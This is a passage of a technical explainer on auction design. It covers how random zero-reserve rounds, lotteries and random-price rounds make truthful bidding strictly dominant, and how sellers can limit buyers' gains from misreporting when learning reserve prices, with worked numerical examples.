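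Kanoria and Nazerzadeh assume a monotone hazard rate, which ensures that values can fall anywhere in the range. They also assume that buyers care about their average earnings over an endless series of rounds. Truthful bidding is then the only best bid in each round, but a buyer can misreport any finite number of times without changing her long-run average. Her average does fall if she misreports in a fixed share of rounds. For a buyer who adds up her earnings over a finite series, or who values early rounds more than later ones, every misreport lowers her expected payoff.

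Truthful bidding is still not strictly dominant. If a rival always bids 0.7, a buyer with a value of 0.4 loses with every bid below 0.7, even in a zero-reserve round, so she is indifferent among them. Escudé and Sinander (2018), in *Strict strategy-proofness*, an earlier version of their paper on strictly strategy-proof auctions, prove that strict dominance requires a buyer's chance of winning to rise with every increase in her bid, for every possible set of rival bids. Suppose the rival bids 0.2 and the buyer's reserve is 0.5. Her chance of winning is zero for bids below 0.2, γ for bids between 0.2 and 0.5, and one for bids above 0.5, so raising her bid within any of these ranges doesn't change it. Her chance of winning rises smoothly only when she averages over many possible rival bids.

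The guarantee assumes that rivals bid truthfully, so an equilibrium in which one buyer always outbids everyone and the others bid zero can survive. Suppose A always bids 1.1 and B always bids zero. The seller learns A's reserve from B's bids, so it is also zero if the seller picks the lowest price when several would have earned the same. A then gets every item for free, whatever γ is. *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* shows that an effective reserve rules out this equilibrium in a single auction with three or more buyers, but a reserve learned from bids of zero has no effect.

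If the ordinary rounds have a fixed minimum that no bids can lower, A no longer has a reason to bid this way, because doing so would sometimes make her pay more than the item is worth to her.

Zero-reserve rounds also do little to stop buyers from cooperating. In the earlier example, B bid 0.26 whenever her value was below 1/2, which nearly doubled A's earnings. With zero-reserve rounds at γ = 0.01, bidding this way costs B about 0.00005 a round, but A still gains about 0.074. A could repay B's loss more than a thousand times over, so zero-reserve rounds prevent careless bids but not a deal between the two buyers.

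### How it can go wrong

If buyers know that every hundredth round has zero reserves, a low-value buyer will bid truthfully in that round but has no reason to do so in the other 99. Choosing one round at random from each block of 100 is better, but once that round has taken place, buyers know that the rest of the block will have ordinary reserves. Drawing independently in each round avoids this, because buyers can't use past rounds to predict whether the next one will have zero reserves.

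The seller has to choose the zero-reserve rounds at random without looking at the bids, and honour the draw even when the reserve would have brought in more. If she held these rounds only when the item would otherwise go unsold, any revenue from them would be extra, but a buyer with a value just above the reserve would have a reason to bid just below it. With a reserve of 0.5, γ = 0.01 and one truthful uniform rival, a buyer with a value of 0.501 would earn 0.0005 on average from a truthful bid and 0.0013 from a bid of 0.499.

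If buyers learn before bidding that a round is ordinary, they again give up no profit by misstating bids that would lose anyway. Buyers could learn this even if the seller doesn't announce the draw. If an exchange sends its minimum prices with the bid request, as Google's did in 2016, a minimum of zero would let buyers tell the zero-reserve rounds from the ordinary ones. The seller could still learn from the zero-reserve rounds alone, but with γ = 0.01 a window of 10,000 rounds contains only about 100 of them. In the two-buyer example, a reserve learned from 100 rival bids costs a little over 1% of revenue.

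Occasional zero reserves don't make truthful bidding the only best response if a rival has too few possible values or too narrow a range of them. If a rival's value is always either $1 or $2, a buyer with a value of $1.50 does equally well with any bid between $1 and $2. The range is too narrow in the earlier example, where A's values run up to $10 and B's only up to $1. Whenever A's value is above $1, every bid above $1 wins at the same price, with or without a reserve. If she bids truthfully, B's reserve is $5 and B never buys. A does just as well if she bids $1.01 for all her higher values, but B's reserve then falls to $1.01.

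A rival who overbids can create such a gap. In the earlier example of the eager auction, B bid 1 whenever her value was above 1/2 and raised A's reserve to 1. Under the highest-only rule, this strategy fails if A keeps bidding truthfully. But A never wins in ordinary rounds, and if she always bids zero, B's reserve falls to zero, as in the example where one buyer always bids 1.1. B then gets every item for free and earns 0.5 a round, compared with 0.083 from truthful bidding. Zero-reserve rounds give A a reason to bid again. With a value of 0.8 and γ = 0.01, she gives up about 0.003 a round by bidding zero. But B never bids between 1/2 and 1, so A does equally well with any bid in that range. If A bids truthfully, B loses money by overbidding, but if A bids 1/2 whenever her value is higher, B still earns about 0.125 a round.

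When there is only one buyer, a zero-reserve round gives her the item for free whatever she bids, so it provides no incentive to bid truthfully. Adding these rounds also costs the seller a fraction γ of revenue, the largest possible loss.

Once the bids are in, the seller can raise more money by pretending that a zero-reserve round is an ordinary one. If the bids are 0.9 and 0.1, keeping the promise costs the seller 0.4. Buyers will take a while to notice. In the two-buyer example, a buyer can be certain that a round had zero reserves when she wins and pays less than 1/2, which happens in 37.5% of zero-reserve rounds. If γ is supposed to be 0.01, she has to go about 800 rounds without such a purchase before the chance of this happening with an honest seller drops to 5%.

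The γ in the cost formula is the probability that the buyer assigns to a zero-reserve round. If the seller announces 0.01 but she believes 0.002, her misreports cost her a fifth as much as they would if she believed the announcement. If she believes there are no such rounds, truthful bidding is again only one of many equally good losing bids.

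## Making truthful bidding strictly dominant whatever the rivals bid

Zero-reserve rounds leave a buyer indifferent among her losing bids if a rival's high bid never varies. To remove this indifference, the seller must make truthful bidding strictly dominant.

Escudé and Sinander call an auction with this property strictly strategy-proof. Such an auction has only one equilibrium, because every buyer will choose her strictly dominant bid. A second-price auction has many equilibria even though it also has a dominant bid, and a first-price auction usually has a single equilibrium but no dominant bid.

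### The condition

Fix the rivals' bids. Let x(b) be the probability that a buyer wins with a bid of b, and let P(b) be her average payment, counting zero when she pays nothing. With a value of v, she expects to earn v·x(b) − P(b). Escudé and Sinander prove that an auction is strictly strategy-proof exactly when two conditions hold for every set of rival bids:

- x(b) rises strictly with b, so that any increase in her bid improves her chance of winning;
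- payments follow the envelope formula, P(b) = P(0) + b·x(b) − ∫_0^b x(s) ds.

Once the seller has decided how often each bid wins, she can choose only the charge for a bid of zero, and the envelope formula then determines every other payment. For example, if the highest rival bid in a second-price auction is 0.3, the probability of winning, x, is 0 for bids below 0.3 and 1 for bids above it. For a bid of 0.8, the integral of x from 0 to 0.8 is 0.5, so the payment is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is the rival's bid.

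To see why both conditions are necessary, let U(v) be what a buyer with value v earns by bidding truthfully, and compare her with a buyer whose value is higher by d. If the second buyer bids v, she wins as often and pays as much as the first, but each win is worth d more to her. She therefore earns U(v) + d·x(v), which must be less than the U(v + d) she earns from a truthful bid. By the same reasoning, the first buyer must lose by bidding v + d. Together these two requirements give

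x(v) < (U(v + d) − U(v))/d < x(v + d).

So x is strictly increasing. As d shrinks to 0, the middle term approaches the rate at which U grows, which must equal x(v). Adding up this growth from 0 to v gives the envelope formula.

Conversely, if both conditions hold, a buyer who bids b instead of v loses

∫_b^v (x(s) − x(b)) ds.

This is the formula for the loss from misreporting in a second-price auction, with x in place of G. Because x is strictly increasing, the loss is positive for every underbid and overbid.

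*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) describes many kinds of truthful procedures using convex functions, which are curves that never bend downwards. Here the curve is U, and its slope is the chance of winning. In a second-price auction, U is flat up to the highest rival bid and then rises in a straight line. A buyer is indifferent among all bids on the same straight piece, so truthful bidding is strictly best only if U has no straight pieces. The same mathematics applies to paying forecasters. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability q of rain and receives $1 minus the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). If she believes the probability is p, reporting q instead of p lowers her expected payment by (p − q)².

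### What the condition rules out

Only an auction that uses randomness can qualify. If the bids alone decide the winner, the chance of winning, x(b), is always 0 or 1, so it cannot rise with every increase in the bid from the lowest to the highest.

A random reserve is not enough either. Suppose the reserve is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Above the highest rival bid, a buyer's chance of winning rises smoothly with her bid, but below it she still never wins, so all those lower bids give her the same payoff. To make truthful bidding strictly dominant, the seller must therefore sometimes give the item to a lower bidder, even when a rival who values it more is ready to pay. The highest bidder can then never be certain of winning.

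Strictness is this demanding only because the seller asks for exact values. Escudé and Sinander give the example of a seller who ignores all bids and never sells. That procedure is not strictly strategy-proof, but the seller could achieve the same outcome by giving each buyer only one possible action, which is then trivially her best. In a more useful example, a single buyer must say yes or no to a price of $5. Unless her value is exactly $5, one answer is strictly better for her. The seller needs no randomness, but he learns only whether her value is above or below $5.

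### Adding a small lottery

Any truthful auction can become strictly strategy-proof through a very small change. In Escudé and Sinander's construction, with values between 0 and 1, the seller runs the ordinary auction with probability 1 − δ. With probability δ, she holds a lottery in which buyer i wins with probability

(bᵢ + 1)/Σⱼ(bⱼ + 1).

If the bids are 0.4 and 0.8, the lower bidder wins the lottery with probability 1.4/3.2, or 44%. She would have won with probability 36% if she had bid 0. Under the envelope formula, the lower bidder pays 0.015 on average in the lottery and the higher bidder pays 0.053.

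The lottery changes each buyer's overall chance of winning by at most δ. Her average payment is a weighted average of what she would pay in the auction and in the lottery, both between 0 and 1, so it also changes by at most δ. If values run up to $10 and δ is 0.001, no buyer's average payment changes by more than a cent, whatever the bids. Escudé and Sinander extend the proof to buyers whose utility is not simply proportional to their chance of winning. By making δ small enough, the seller can keep her expected revenue and the total value the auction creates as close as she likes to their old levels.

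The "+ 1" in the formula makes a buyer's chance of winning rise with her bid even when all the rivals bid zero. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, mention a lottery with odds proportional to the bids. In that lottery, if all the rivals bid zero, any positive bid wins for certain, so raising it doesn't improve the buyer's chance.

The lottery is more useful as a proof than as a practical tool. In the example of two buyers with uniform values, a lottery round earns the seller about 0.056 instead of 5/12, partly because even a buyer who bids zero wins at least a third of the time and pays nothing. The incentive to bid truthfully is also weak. If a rival bids 0.7, a buyer with a value of 0.4 loses only 0.017 in a lottery round by bidding zero instead of 0.4.

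### Random-price rounds

A random-price round costs the seller less and penalizes misreports more. It replaces the ordinary auction with probability γ, and buyers bid without knowing which kind of round they are in.

1. The seller picks one buyer at random, without looking at the bids.
2. She draws a price p that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the highest possible value.
3. If the chosen buyer bid at least p, she gets the item and pays p. Otherwise the item goes unsold.

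With two buyers, a bid of b wins with probability b/2 and pays b²/4 on average. A buyer with value v therefore expects

vb/2 − b²/4 = v²/4 − (v − b)²/4,

so misreporting costs her (v − b)²/4. The rivals' bids do not appear in this expression. With n buyers the cost is (v − b)²/(2n), because each buyer is less likely to be the one chosen.

In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) call this procedure the staircase auction and use it to help bidding algorithms learn to bid truthfully. They also prove that mixing any truthful auction with a strictly truthful one gives a strictly truthful auction. A misreport never raises the bidder's expected payoff in the truthful auction and always lowers it in the strictly truthful one, so it lowers the bidder's expected payoff in the mixture.

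The table shows the chance that a buyer wins against a rival who always bids 0.7. In the last two columns, the special rounds replace 1% of ordinary rounds without a reserve.

| Her bid | Second-price auction, no reserve | Random reserve between 0 and 1 | 1% lottery rounds | 1% random-price rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.0010 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.0020 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.0048 | 0.0030 |
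| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9951 | 0.9940 |

The lottery gives low bidders the item more often, but raising a bid increases the chance of winning more in the random-price round, and incentives depend only on how much that chance rises with the bid.

Random-price rounds also work in several cases where zero-reserve rounds failed. In the example where A's values run up to $10 and B's only up to $1, A could bid $1.01 when her value was $8 and lose nothing. If 1% of rounds have a random price between $0 and $10, this misreport costs her about 1.2 cents per round on average.

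The equilibrium in which A always bids 1.1 and B always bids zero also disappears. With γ = 0.01, B gives up 0.0016 by bidding zero when her value is 0.8, so she bids truthfully instead. Her bids then raise the price A pays and the reserve the seller learns for A, and A loses money by bidding more than her own value.

Strict dominance holds only within a round, so a rival whose later bids depend on a buyer's current bid can still give her a reason to misreport. Rare random-price rounds do not prevent a deal between the two buyers either. In the earlier example, B bids 0.26 whenever her value is below 1/2. At γ = 0.01, she loses about 0.00003 a round by doing this, while A gains more than a thousand times as much.

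No other design could guarantee a much larger penalty for misreporting. Suppose values run from $0 to $1 in whole cents. A buyer's chance of winning can rise by at most 1 over the hundred steps, so at some step it rises by no more than 1/100. Misreporting by one cent at that step costs the buyer at most a hundredth of a cent. The two-buyer random-price round guarantees a penalty of a quarter of that amount, and Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no auction can guarantee one of a larger order of magnitude.

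Bergemann and Morris had used the same round in 2009 for a different problem. In their model, a buyer's value is her own estimate plus a fraction w of the sum of her rivals' estimates. Truthful bidding is no longer dominant, because a buyer who expects a rival to understate an estimate by 0.2 will overstate her own by 0.2w to compensate. With two buyers and w = 1/2, if a rival's report can be wrong by at most 1, a buyer should never misreport by more than 1/2. Knowing this, the rival should never misreport by more than 1/4, and so on until only truthful reports remain. With n buyers, the argument works if w is below 1/(n − 1). It also requires every misreport to lower the buyer's payoff, which a second-price auction cannot ensure.

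### Eliciting one person's value

Selling to one person at a random price is older than either of these uses. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, wanted to estimate how much utility a person gets from different amounts of money. In their experiment, the person owned a gamble and named the lowest price at which she would sell it. The experimenter then drew a random offer and bought the gamble at that offer if it was at least her price. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) defines the buyer's version, in which the price is drawn uniformly between the lowest and highest possible values, and notes that it is widely used in behavioural experiments to measure what people are willing to pay.

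For a single buyer, the procedure is the same as a random-price round in which the seller always chooses her. Bidding b when her value is v lowers her expected payoff by (v − b)²/2. The guarantee assumes that she maximizes expected utility. If the item is itself a gamble, a buyer who does not maximize expected utility may have a reason to bid something other than her true value.

People also misunderstand the procedure. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, had people name a selling price for a card worth exactly $2 to them. Only about one in six named a price within 5 cents of $2, and some apparently believed they would receive the price they named. A strict penalty therefore helps only if the buyer knows how the price is set.

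The procedure also doesn't ensure that a buyer finds out what the item is worth to her. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* gives an example in which learning about a product costs more than it could be worth to anyone, so people report their uninformed guesses. They truthfully report what they believe, but the researcher learns little about the product.

*Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent* (2018) solves a related problem for an owner who wants an expert to appraise an object. The owner secretly sets a price, which is usually the object's average value but rarely a random one. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth anything between $0 and $20,000. An expert who inspects it before naming her value can avoid paying the usual price of $10,000 when the car is worth less, which saves her $2,500 on average. An inspection costs $100 to $200, so she will inspect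 the car. The rare random price then gives her a reason to report the exact value and not just whether it exceeds $10,000.

### Choosing between the two kinds of round

In the two-buyer example, a zero-reserve round costs the seller 1/12, and a misreport in it costs the buyer (v − b)²/2 on average. In a random-price round, the item sells at price p with probability 1 − p, so the seller earns the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6 instead of 5/12, a loss of 1/4. A misreport in this round costs the buyer (v − b)²/4, whatever the rival bids.

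The seller therefore needs twice as many random-price rounds as zero-reserve rounds to impose the same average penalty, and each costs her three times as much. If misreporting is worth 0.0001 to a buyer, she needs random-price rounds 4% of the time to deter misreports of 0.1 or more. These rounds cost her 2.4% of revenue, compared with 0.4% for zero-reserve rounds.

Buyers as a group lose nothing from the more expensive random-price rounds. A buyer with value v expects to earn v²/4 in such a round. Averaged over her possible values, this is 1/12, the same as in an ordinary round with a reserve of 1/2. But buyers with low values gain at the expense of those with high ones. A buyer with a value of 0.4 expects to earn 0.04 instead of nothing, and a buyer with a value of 1 expects to earn 0.25 instead of 0.375.

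The comparison changes as the number of buyers grows. The table shows how much the seller loses by running one special round of each kind, and how much a buyer with a value of 0.4 loses by bidding zero in that round, when all values are uniformly distributed and the rivals bid truthfully.

| Buyers | Zero reserve: seller's loss | Zero reserve: cost of bidding 0 | Random price: seller's loss | Random price: cost of bidding 0 |
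|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.25 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.36 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 0.65 | 0.008 |

Zero-reserve rounds give more incentive per unit of lost revenue in every row, but with ten buyers that incentive is negligible no matter how often the seller holds them. If the seller instead holds random-price rounds 1.25% of the time, bidding zero costs the low-value buyer 0.0001 a round, and the seller loses about 1% of revenue.

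The seller can reduce that loss by holding the ordinary auction among the remaining buyers when the chosen buyer's bid is below the random price. The same personal reserves apply, and only the highest remaining bidder can win. The chosen buyer's incentives do not change, because she has already lost, and the others still face prices that do not depend on their own bids. This cuts the loss per random-price round from 1/4 to 1/8 with two buyers and from 0.65 to 0.25 with ten.

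The seller can also draw the price from a narrower range. If she is sure that the best reserve lies between 0.3 and 0.7, a price drawn from that range earns 0.237 in the two-buyer example instead of 0.167. It also raises a buyer's loss from a misreport within the range from 0.25(v − b)² to 0.625(v − b)². But buyers with values below 0.3 then have no strict reason to report them exactly, as with a special reserve of 0.3.

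Zero-reserve rounds are better when a few buyers have similar values that change from round to round. Random-price rounds are worth their higher cost when one buyer nearly always wins, when the rivals' bids hardly vary, or when there are so many buyers that those with low values have almost no chance of winning. A seller who is unsure how the rivals bid can combine the two, using frequent zero-reserve rounds for the usual case and a few random-price rounds in case the rivals' bids do not vary.

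With only one buyer, zero-reserve rounds give no incentive to bid truthfully, so the seller has to use random prices. Each random-price round earns 1/6 instead of 1/4, a loss of 1/12. A seller who wants to learn a reserve has to use the buyer's own bids, because there are no others.

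## Limiting the gain from misreporting when a buyer's own bids must be used

A seller with only one buyer, or with very different buyers, cannot rely on other buyers' bids to set reserves. He has to learn each buyer's reserve from her own bids, which always gives her some reason to misreport, but he can keep her misreports small.

### The square-root bound

Suppose the seller holds random-price rounds with probability γ. Bidding b instead of v then costs a buyer at least γc(v − b)² on average, where c is 1/2 for a single buyer and 1/(2n) for n buyers with values between 0 and 1. Let G be the most that changing this one bid can add to her earnings in all later rounds. The misreport can pay only if G exceeds its cost, so no profitable misreport is larger than

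√(G/(γc)).

With γ = 0.01, c = 1/2 and G = 0.000005, this is √0.001, or about 0.03. On an item worth up to $1, the buyer would never misstate her value by more than about 3 cents. Because of the square root, the seller must cut G by a factor of 100 to cut the largest misreport by a factor of 10.

Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, prove a bound of this form for returning buyers who arrive one at a time. It holds for every bid in every Nash equilibrium, because a buyer who bid further from her value than the bound allows would gain more immediately by bidding her value in those rounds than she could lose later.

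Raising γ also shrinks the misreports, but random prices reduce revenue. With one buyer and uniform values, the seller loses an average of 1/12 in each random-price round. If the buyer lowers every bid by d, the revenue-maximizing price for those bids is (1 − d)/2, and the seller earns about d/2 less than he would from truthful bids. The table shows both losses for G = 0.000005, assuming the buyer lowers her bids as much as the bound allows.

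| γ | Largest misreport | Loss from random prices | Loss from shading | Total, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.0008 | 0.0158 | 6.7% |
| 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.0038 | 0.0075 | 4.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0083 | 0.0050 | 5.3% |

The best choice is γ = (18G)^(1/3), which makes the total loss proportional to the cube root of G. The seller must therefore cut G by a factor of eight to halve his loss.

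Under an ordinary learning rule, G is far too large for this to work. Suppose the seller offers the price that would have earned the most on the buyer's last W bids. Lowering all of these bids by d lowers the price by d/2, so lowering one of them lowers the price by d/(2W) on average. A bid stays in the window for W rounds, and the buyer buys in about half of them. Lowering one bid by d therefore saves her about d/4, however long the window is. With γ = 0.01, the random-price rounds make this misreport cost her only 0.005d², which is less than d/4 for every d up to 1.

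### A buyer who does not discount the future

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, study a seller who offers the same buyer a price in every round, which she accepts or rejects. He announces his pricing algorithm, and she chooses the strategy that earns her the most over all rounds. They measure the seller's loss by strategic regret, the revenue he would have earned by offering a truthful buyer the best fixed price minus his actual revenue.

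The usual measure of regret can be misleading because it compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned given the buyer's actual decisions. If a buyer with a value of 0.8 rejects every price above 0.01, the best price in hindsight is 0.01, and an algorithm with low regret in the usual sense will soon offer that price.

Amin and colleagues prove that if the buyer does not discount the future, every algorithm has strategic regret of at least T/12 over T rounds against some buyer. A simple case shows why and gives a larger lower bound. Suppose the buyer's value is either 1/2 in every round or 1 in every round, and the seller does not know which.

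- A buyer with value 1/2 buys in some share x of the rounds. She pays at most x/2 a round on average, since otherwise she would do better never to buy. The seller falls short of 1/2 a round by at least (1 − x)/2.
- A buyer with value 1 can copy her and earn at least x/2 a round. The seller therefore gets at most 1 − x/2 from her, and falls short of 1 by at least x/2.

The two shortfalls add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4. *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2024) proves the same bound of T/4 for every posted-price rule that makes truthful reporting an equilibrium.

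The seller can still get a good estimate of the distribution of this buyer's values quickly by drawing every price at random, since she then has no reason to lie. But he cannot profit from the estimate, because a buyer who expects him to use it will change her behaviour beforehand.

Positive results therefore assume either that each buyer takes part in only a small share of the rounds or that buyers are less patient than the seller. An impatient buyer values a dollar earned in the next round at β dollars now, where the discount factor β is below 1. A dollar in every round from now on is worth H = 1/(1 − β) dollars to her, so H measures how many rounds ahead she effectively plans. If β = 0.99, for example, H is 100. Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are impatient because they want to reach people who have just visited their sites, and because advertising a film is almost worthless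 long after its release.

### Buyers whose value never changes

If the buyer's value is the same in every round, the seller only has to learn that value. The simplest algorithm of Amin and colleagues starts with a price of 1, multiplies it by √T/(1 + √T) after each rejection and keeps it the same after an acceptance. Once the buyer starts accepting she never stops, so she only has to decide when to start.

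With a million rounds, each rejection lowers the price by 0.1%. Suppose a buyer's value is 0.8 and β is 0.99. Rejecting a price p costs her 0.8 − p now and saves 0.1% of p in every later round, which is worth about 0.1p to her. She therefore starts accepting when p falls to about 0.73, after about 320 rejections. From then on, the seller earns 9% less than her value in every round. With β = 0.9, he would lose only about 1%.

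The 2014 sequel, *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, proves that no algorithm in a broad family of this kind can guarantee regret below the order of √T. It also gives an algorithm that comes within a factor of log T of the best possible regret by discouraging the buyer from rejecting prices below her value.

*Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) describes how a seller can limit his lost revenue to the best possible growth rate, log log T, where T is the number of rounds. Between a million rounds and a trillion, log log T grows only from 2.6 to 3.3. The method builds on a search designed for truthful buyers. In that search, the seller raises the price in equal steps until the buyer rejects it, returns to the last price she accepted, and starts again with the square of the previous step. Steps of 1/4, 1/16,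 1/256 and 1/65,536 narrow down her value very quickly, and each stage costs him about the same amount.

To deter false rejections, the seller repeats a rejected price for r rounds before offering a lower one. He never goes below a, the last price the buyer accepted. If she falsely rejects p, she gives up v − p at once, and the later, lower prices are worth at most β^r·H·(v − a) to her. With β = 0.9 and r = 50, a false rejection is profitable only if v − p is less than about 5% of v − a. With β = 0.99, the seller would need about 760 repetitions for the same effect.

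With several buyers, the proof for one buyer no longer applies, because each buyer is unsure what the others will do. Drutsa solves this by dealing with one buyer per round. The seller sets everyone else's reserve at 1/(1 − β₀), where β₀ is an upper limit on the buyers' discount factors. For β₀ = 0.99, this is 100 times the highest possible value, so no later gain could make up for buying at that price. The seller searches for each buyer's value in turn and drops buyers once it is clear that someone else's value is higher. The regret, now measured against the highest value, is still of order log log T, even if the buyers' beliefs about each other are wrong.

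Competition among buyers can limit the gain from misreporting even when buyers are patient. In the 2014 version of *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, each buyer's value is the same in every round, and buyers do not discount future rounds. Buyers know whether the items are of high or low type, but the seller does not. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh propose a threshold mechanism, in which the reserve starts low and rises permanently once any bid exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.

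Suppose two buyers have values uniform between $0 and $1 if the type is low and between $1 and $5 if it is high, and the two types are equally likely. The best reserve is 50 cents for the low type and $2.50 for the high type. The seller starts at 50 cents and switches to $2.50 after any bid above $1. If the type is high, a buyer gains nothing by hiding her value, because her truthful rival's bid triggers the increase anyway. The seller earns about $1.45 a round, 5% more than the $1.38 from the best constant reserve. In Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's own examples, the seller's gain is as high as 23%.

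If the two ranges overlap, the rival's value may be below the threshold even when the type is high, and a buyer can then sometimes gain by hiding her own value. The mechanism is therefore claimed to be only approximately truthful. With one buyer it fails completely. If her value is $4, she pays $2.50 in later rounds if she bids truthfully, but she gets the item for 50 cents every time if she bids $1.

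### Using bids late or rarely

When values change from round to round, the seller needs many bids to learn their distribution. He can reduce G by waiting before he uses them. If a bid cannot affect any price for the next D rounds, and the buyer can gain at most 1 in each round after that, then G is at most β^D·H. With β = 0.99, a delay of about 1,700 rounds brings this bound down to 0.000005. He could instead use each bid immediately but only with a small probability ρ, which makes G at most ρH. To get the same bound, he would have to use only one bid in 20 million.

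In another algorithm by Amin and colleagues, the seller works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase, he tries every price on a short list for the same number of rounds, then offers the most profitable one until the phase ends. The buyer can influence his choice only during the trial, and the longer the trial, the more purchases she must give up to do so. Amin and colleagues assume that the share of values above a price changes smoothly with the price. Otherwise, two almost identical prices could earn the seller very different amounts, and the buyer could get him to choose the worse one while giving up almost nothing.

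*Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2020) combines the delay with random prices in a policy for buyers who may differ greatly. Each buyer's value is a weighted sum of the item's features plus random noise, and the weights vary by buyer. The seller estimates each buyer's weights and sets her a personal reserve under the highest-only rule. Phases again double in length, and he uses the records from one phase to set prices in the next. In each round of a phase with ℓ rounds, there is a 1/ℓ probability that he offers the item to a randomly chosen buyer at a random price, so this happens about once per phase.

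Even such a rare offer deters most misreports, because the delay makes the later gain small. In a phase of a million rounds with a single buyer and β = 0.99, the random offer makes a misreport of 0.1 cost her 0.005 × 0.000001 on average, or five billionths. When s rounds remain in the phase, she can gain at most 100 × 0.99^s, which falls below that cost once s exceeds about 2,400. She can therefore profit from such a misreport only in the last 0.24% of the phase.

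The seller also ignores the exact amount of a buyer's bid when he estimates her weights, and uses only whether she won and the price she had to beat. Suppose her value is 0.8, her reserve is 0.5 and she has no rival. A bid of 0.6 leaves the same record as a bid of 0.8. She would have to bid below 0.5 to change the record, and she would then lose a profit of 0.3.

The regret has one part that would exist even with truthful buyers and another, of order (log T)²/(log(1/β))², that comes from their misreports. The second part is about 110 times larger for β = 0.99 than for β = 0.9. The seller can run the policy without knowing β, but he must know the distribution of the noise. Golrezaei and colleagues give two variants for a seller who knows less. If he knows the shape of the distribution but not its scale, he makes random offers in the first √ℓ rounds of each phase. If the distribution changes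 over time, he makes them in the first ℓ^(2/3) rounds, and regret is measured against a seller who sets prices for the worst distribution he considers possible.

Ai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach in Multi-Phase Second-Price Auction Design*, extend this approach to auctions where the seller's earlier decisions change what later items are worth to the buyers. They limit what buyers gain from misreporting by using "buffer periods" and rarely changing the pricing policy. Over K episodes the seller's regret grows like √K, whether or not he knows the noise distribution.

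Huh and Kandasamy (2025) reduce G by sampling. After each round the seller secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to pass the bid to his learning algorithm. A bid that is not passed on cannot affect later prices, or the other buyers' behaviour, since they never see it. The method works with any standard learning algorithm and for any sequence of values. The guarantee holds even in the worst equilibrium, while earlier results for several buyers may hold only in some equilibria.

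This generality makes learning very slow. If 10% of rounds have random prices and β is at most 0.9, the seller uses about one bid in 18 million. The proof needs such a low rate because it allows for the possibility that a single used bid changes every later price from the worst possible to the best possible. A seller who adjusts prices to the item's features also faces a computational limit. Huh and Kandasamy prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm of this type can match the best pricing formula, even when all bids are truthful.

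The delay is easier to use, but its length depends on how patient buyers are. Amin and colleagues note that one advertiser may want thousands of ad views a day. If there are 10,000 auctions a day and she plans about a week ahead, H is 70,000 rather than 100. To bring G down to 0.000005, the seller would have to wait about 1.6 million rounds, or 23 weeks, before using a bid.

### Differential privacy

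Delays and sampling limit when and how often the seller uses a bid. A third approach limits how much any one bid can change his prices, so that no single bid can decide which of two prices he chooses when both have earned almost the same revenue.

Differential privacy was developed to protect people whose data go into published statistics. Applied to prices, it requires the seller to choose at random, with probabilities that hardly depend on any single bid. A rule is η-differentially private if, for any two records that differ in one bid and any set A of prices,

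probability of a price in A under the first record ≤ e^η × probability of a price in A under the second.

With η = 0.01, changing one bid makes any set of prices at most about 1% more likely. If the buyer earns between 0 and 1 in a round, and nobody else changes their bids in response, her misreport can raise her expected earnings in that round by at most about η. G is then at most about ηH, and the largest profitable misreport is about √(ηH/(γc)).

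Limiting the gain from misreporting is difficult because a misreport can change a later price, which can change other buyers' later bids, which can change further prices. In *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, Huang, Liu and Wang (2018) therefore need the seller's whole sequence of choices to be stable, not just each choice separately. The seller keeps a running total of what each candidate price would have earned, adds random noise to the totals and offers the price with the highest noisy total.

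Huang, Liu and Wang use tree aggregation, in which the seller adds noise to the sums of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and builds each running total from a few blocks. The total for seven rounds, for example, combines rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7. Over a million rounds each bid enters only about 20 blocks, so a little noise in each block is enough to hide the bid. Adding fresh noise to each of the million running totals would drown out the information in them.

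The seller also sets a random price in a small share of rounds. For any sequence of values, the seller's average loss per round is at most α once the number of rounds T is of order 1/α⁴, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that depends on the buyers' patience. A rough calculation explains the fourth power. Suppose the seller accepts misreports up to α and sets random prices in a share α of the rounds. A misreport of α then costs the buyer about α³/2, so ηH must be no larger than that, where H is the buyer's horizon in rounds. The noise costs the seller about 1/η in total, or 1/(ηT) per round, which is below α once T exceeds 2H/α⁴. For a loss of 5%, T must be at least 320,000H.

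Huang, Liu and Wang assume that buyers are impatient or that each takes part in a small share of the rounds, and that a buyer sees only the results of her own rounds. When several buyers compete, a misreport can also reveal something to rivals through who wins and what they pay. To hide this, the seller must sell many copies of the item at once. With 100 buyers and a permitted loss of 10%, their formula gives about 10,000 copies per round, ignoring constant factors, so their method does not help a seller with a single item.

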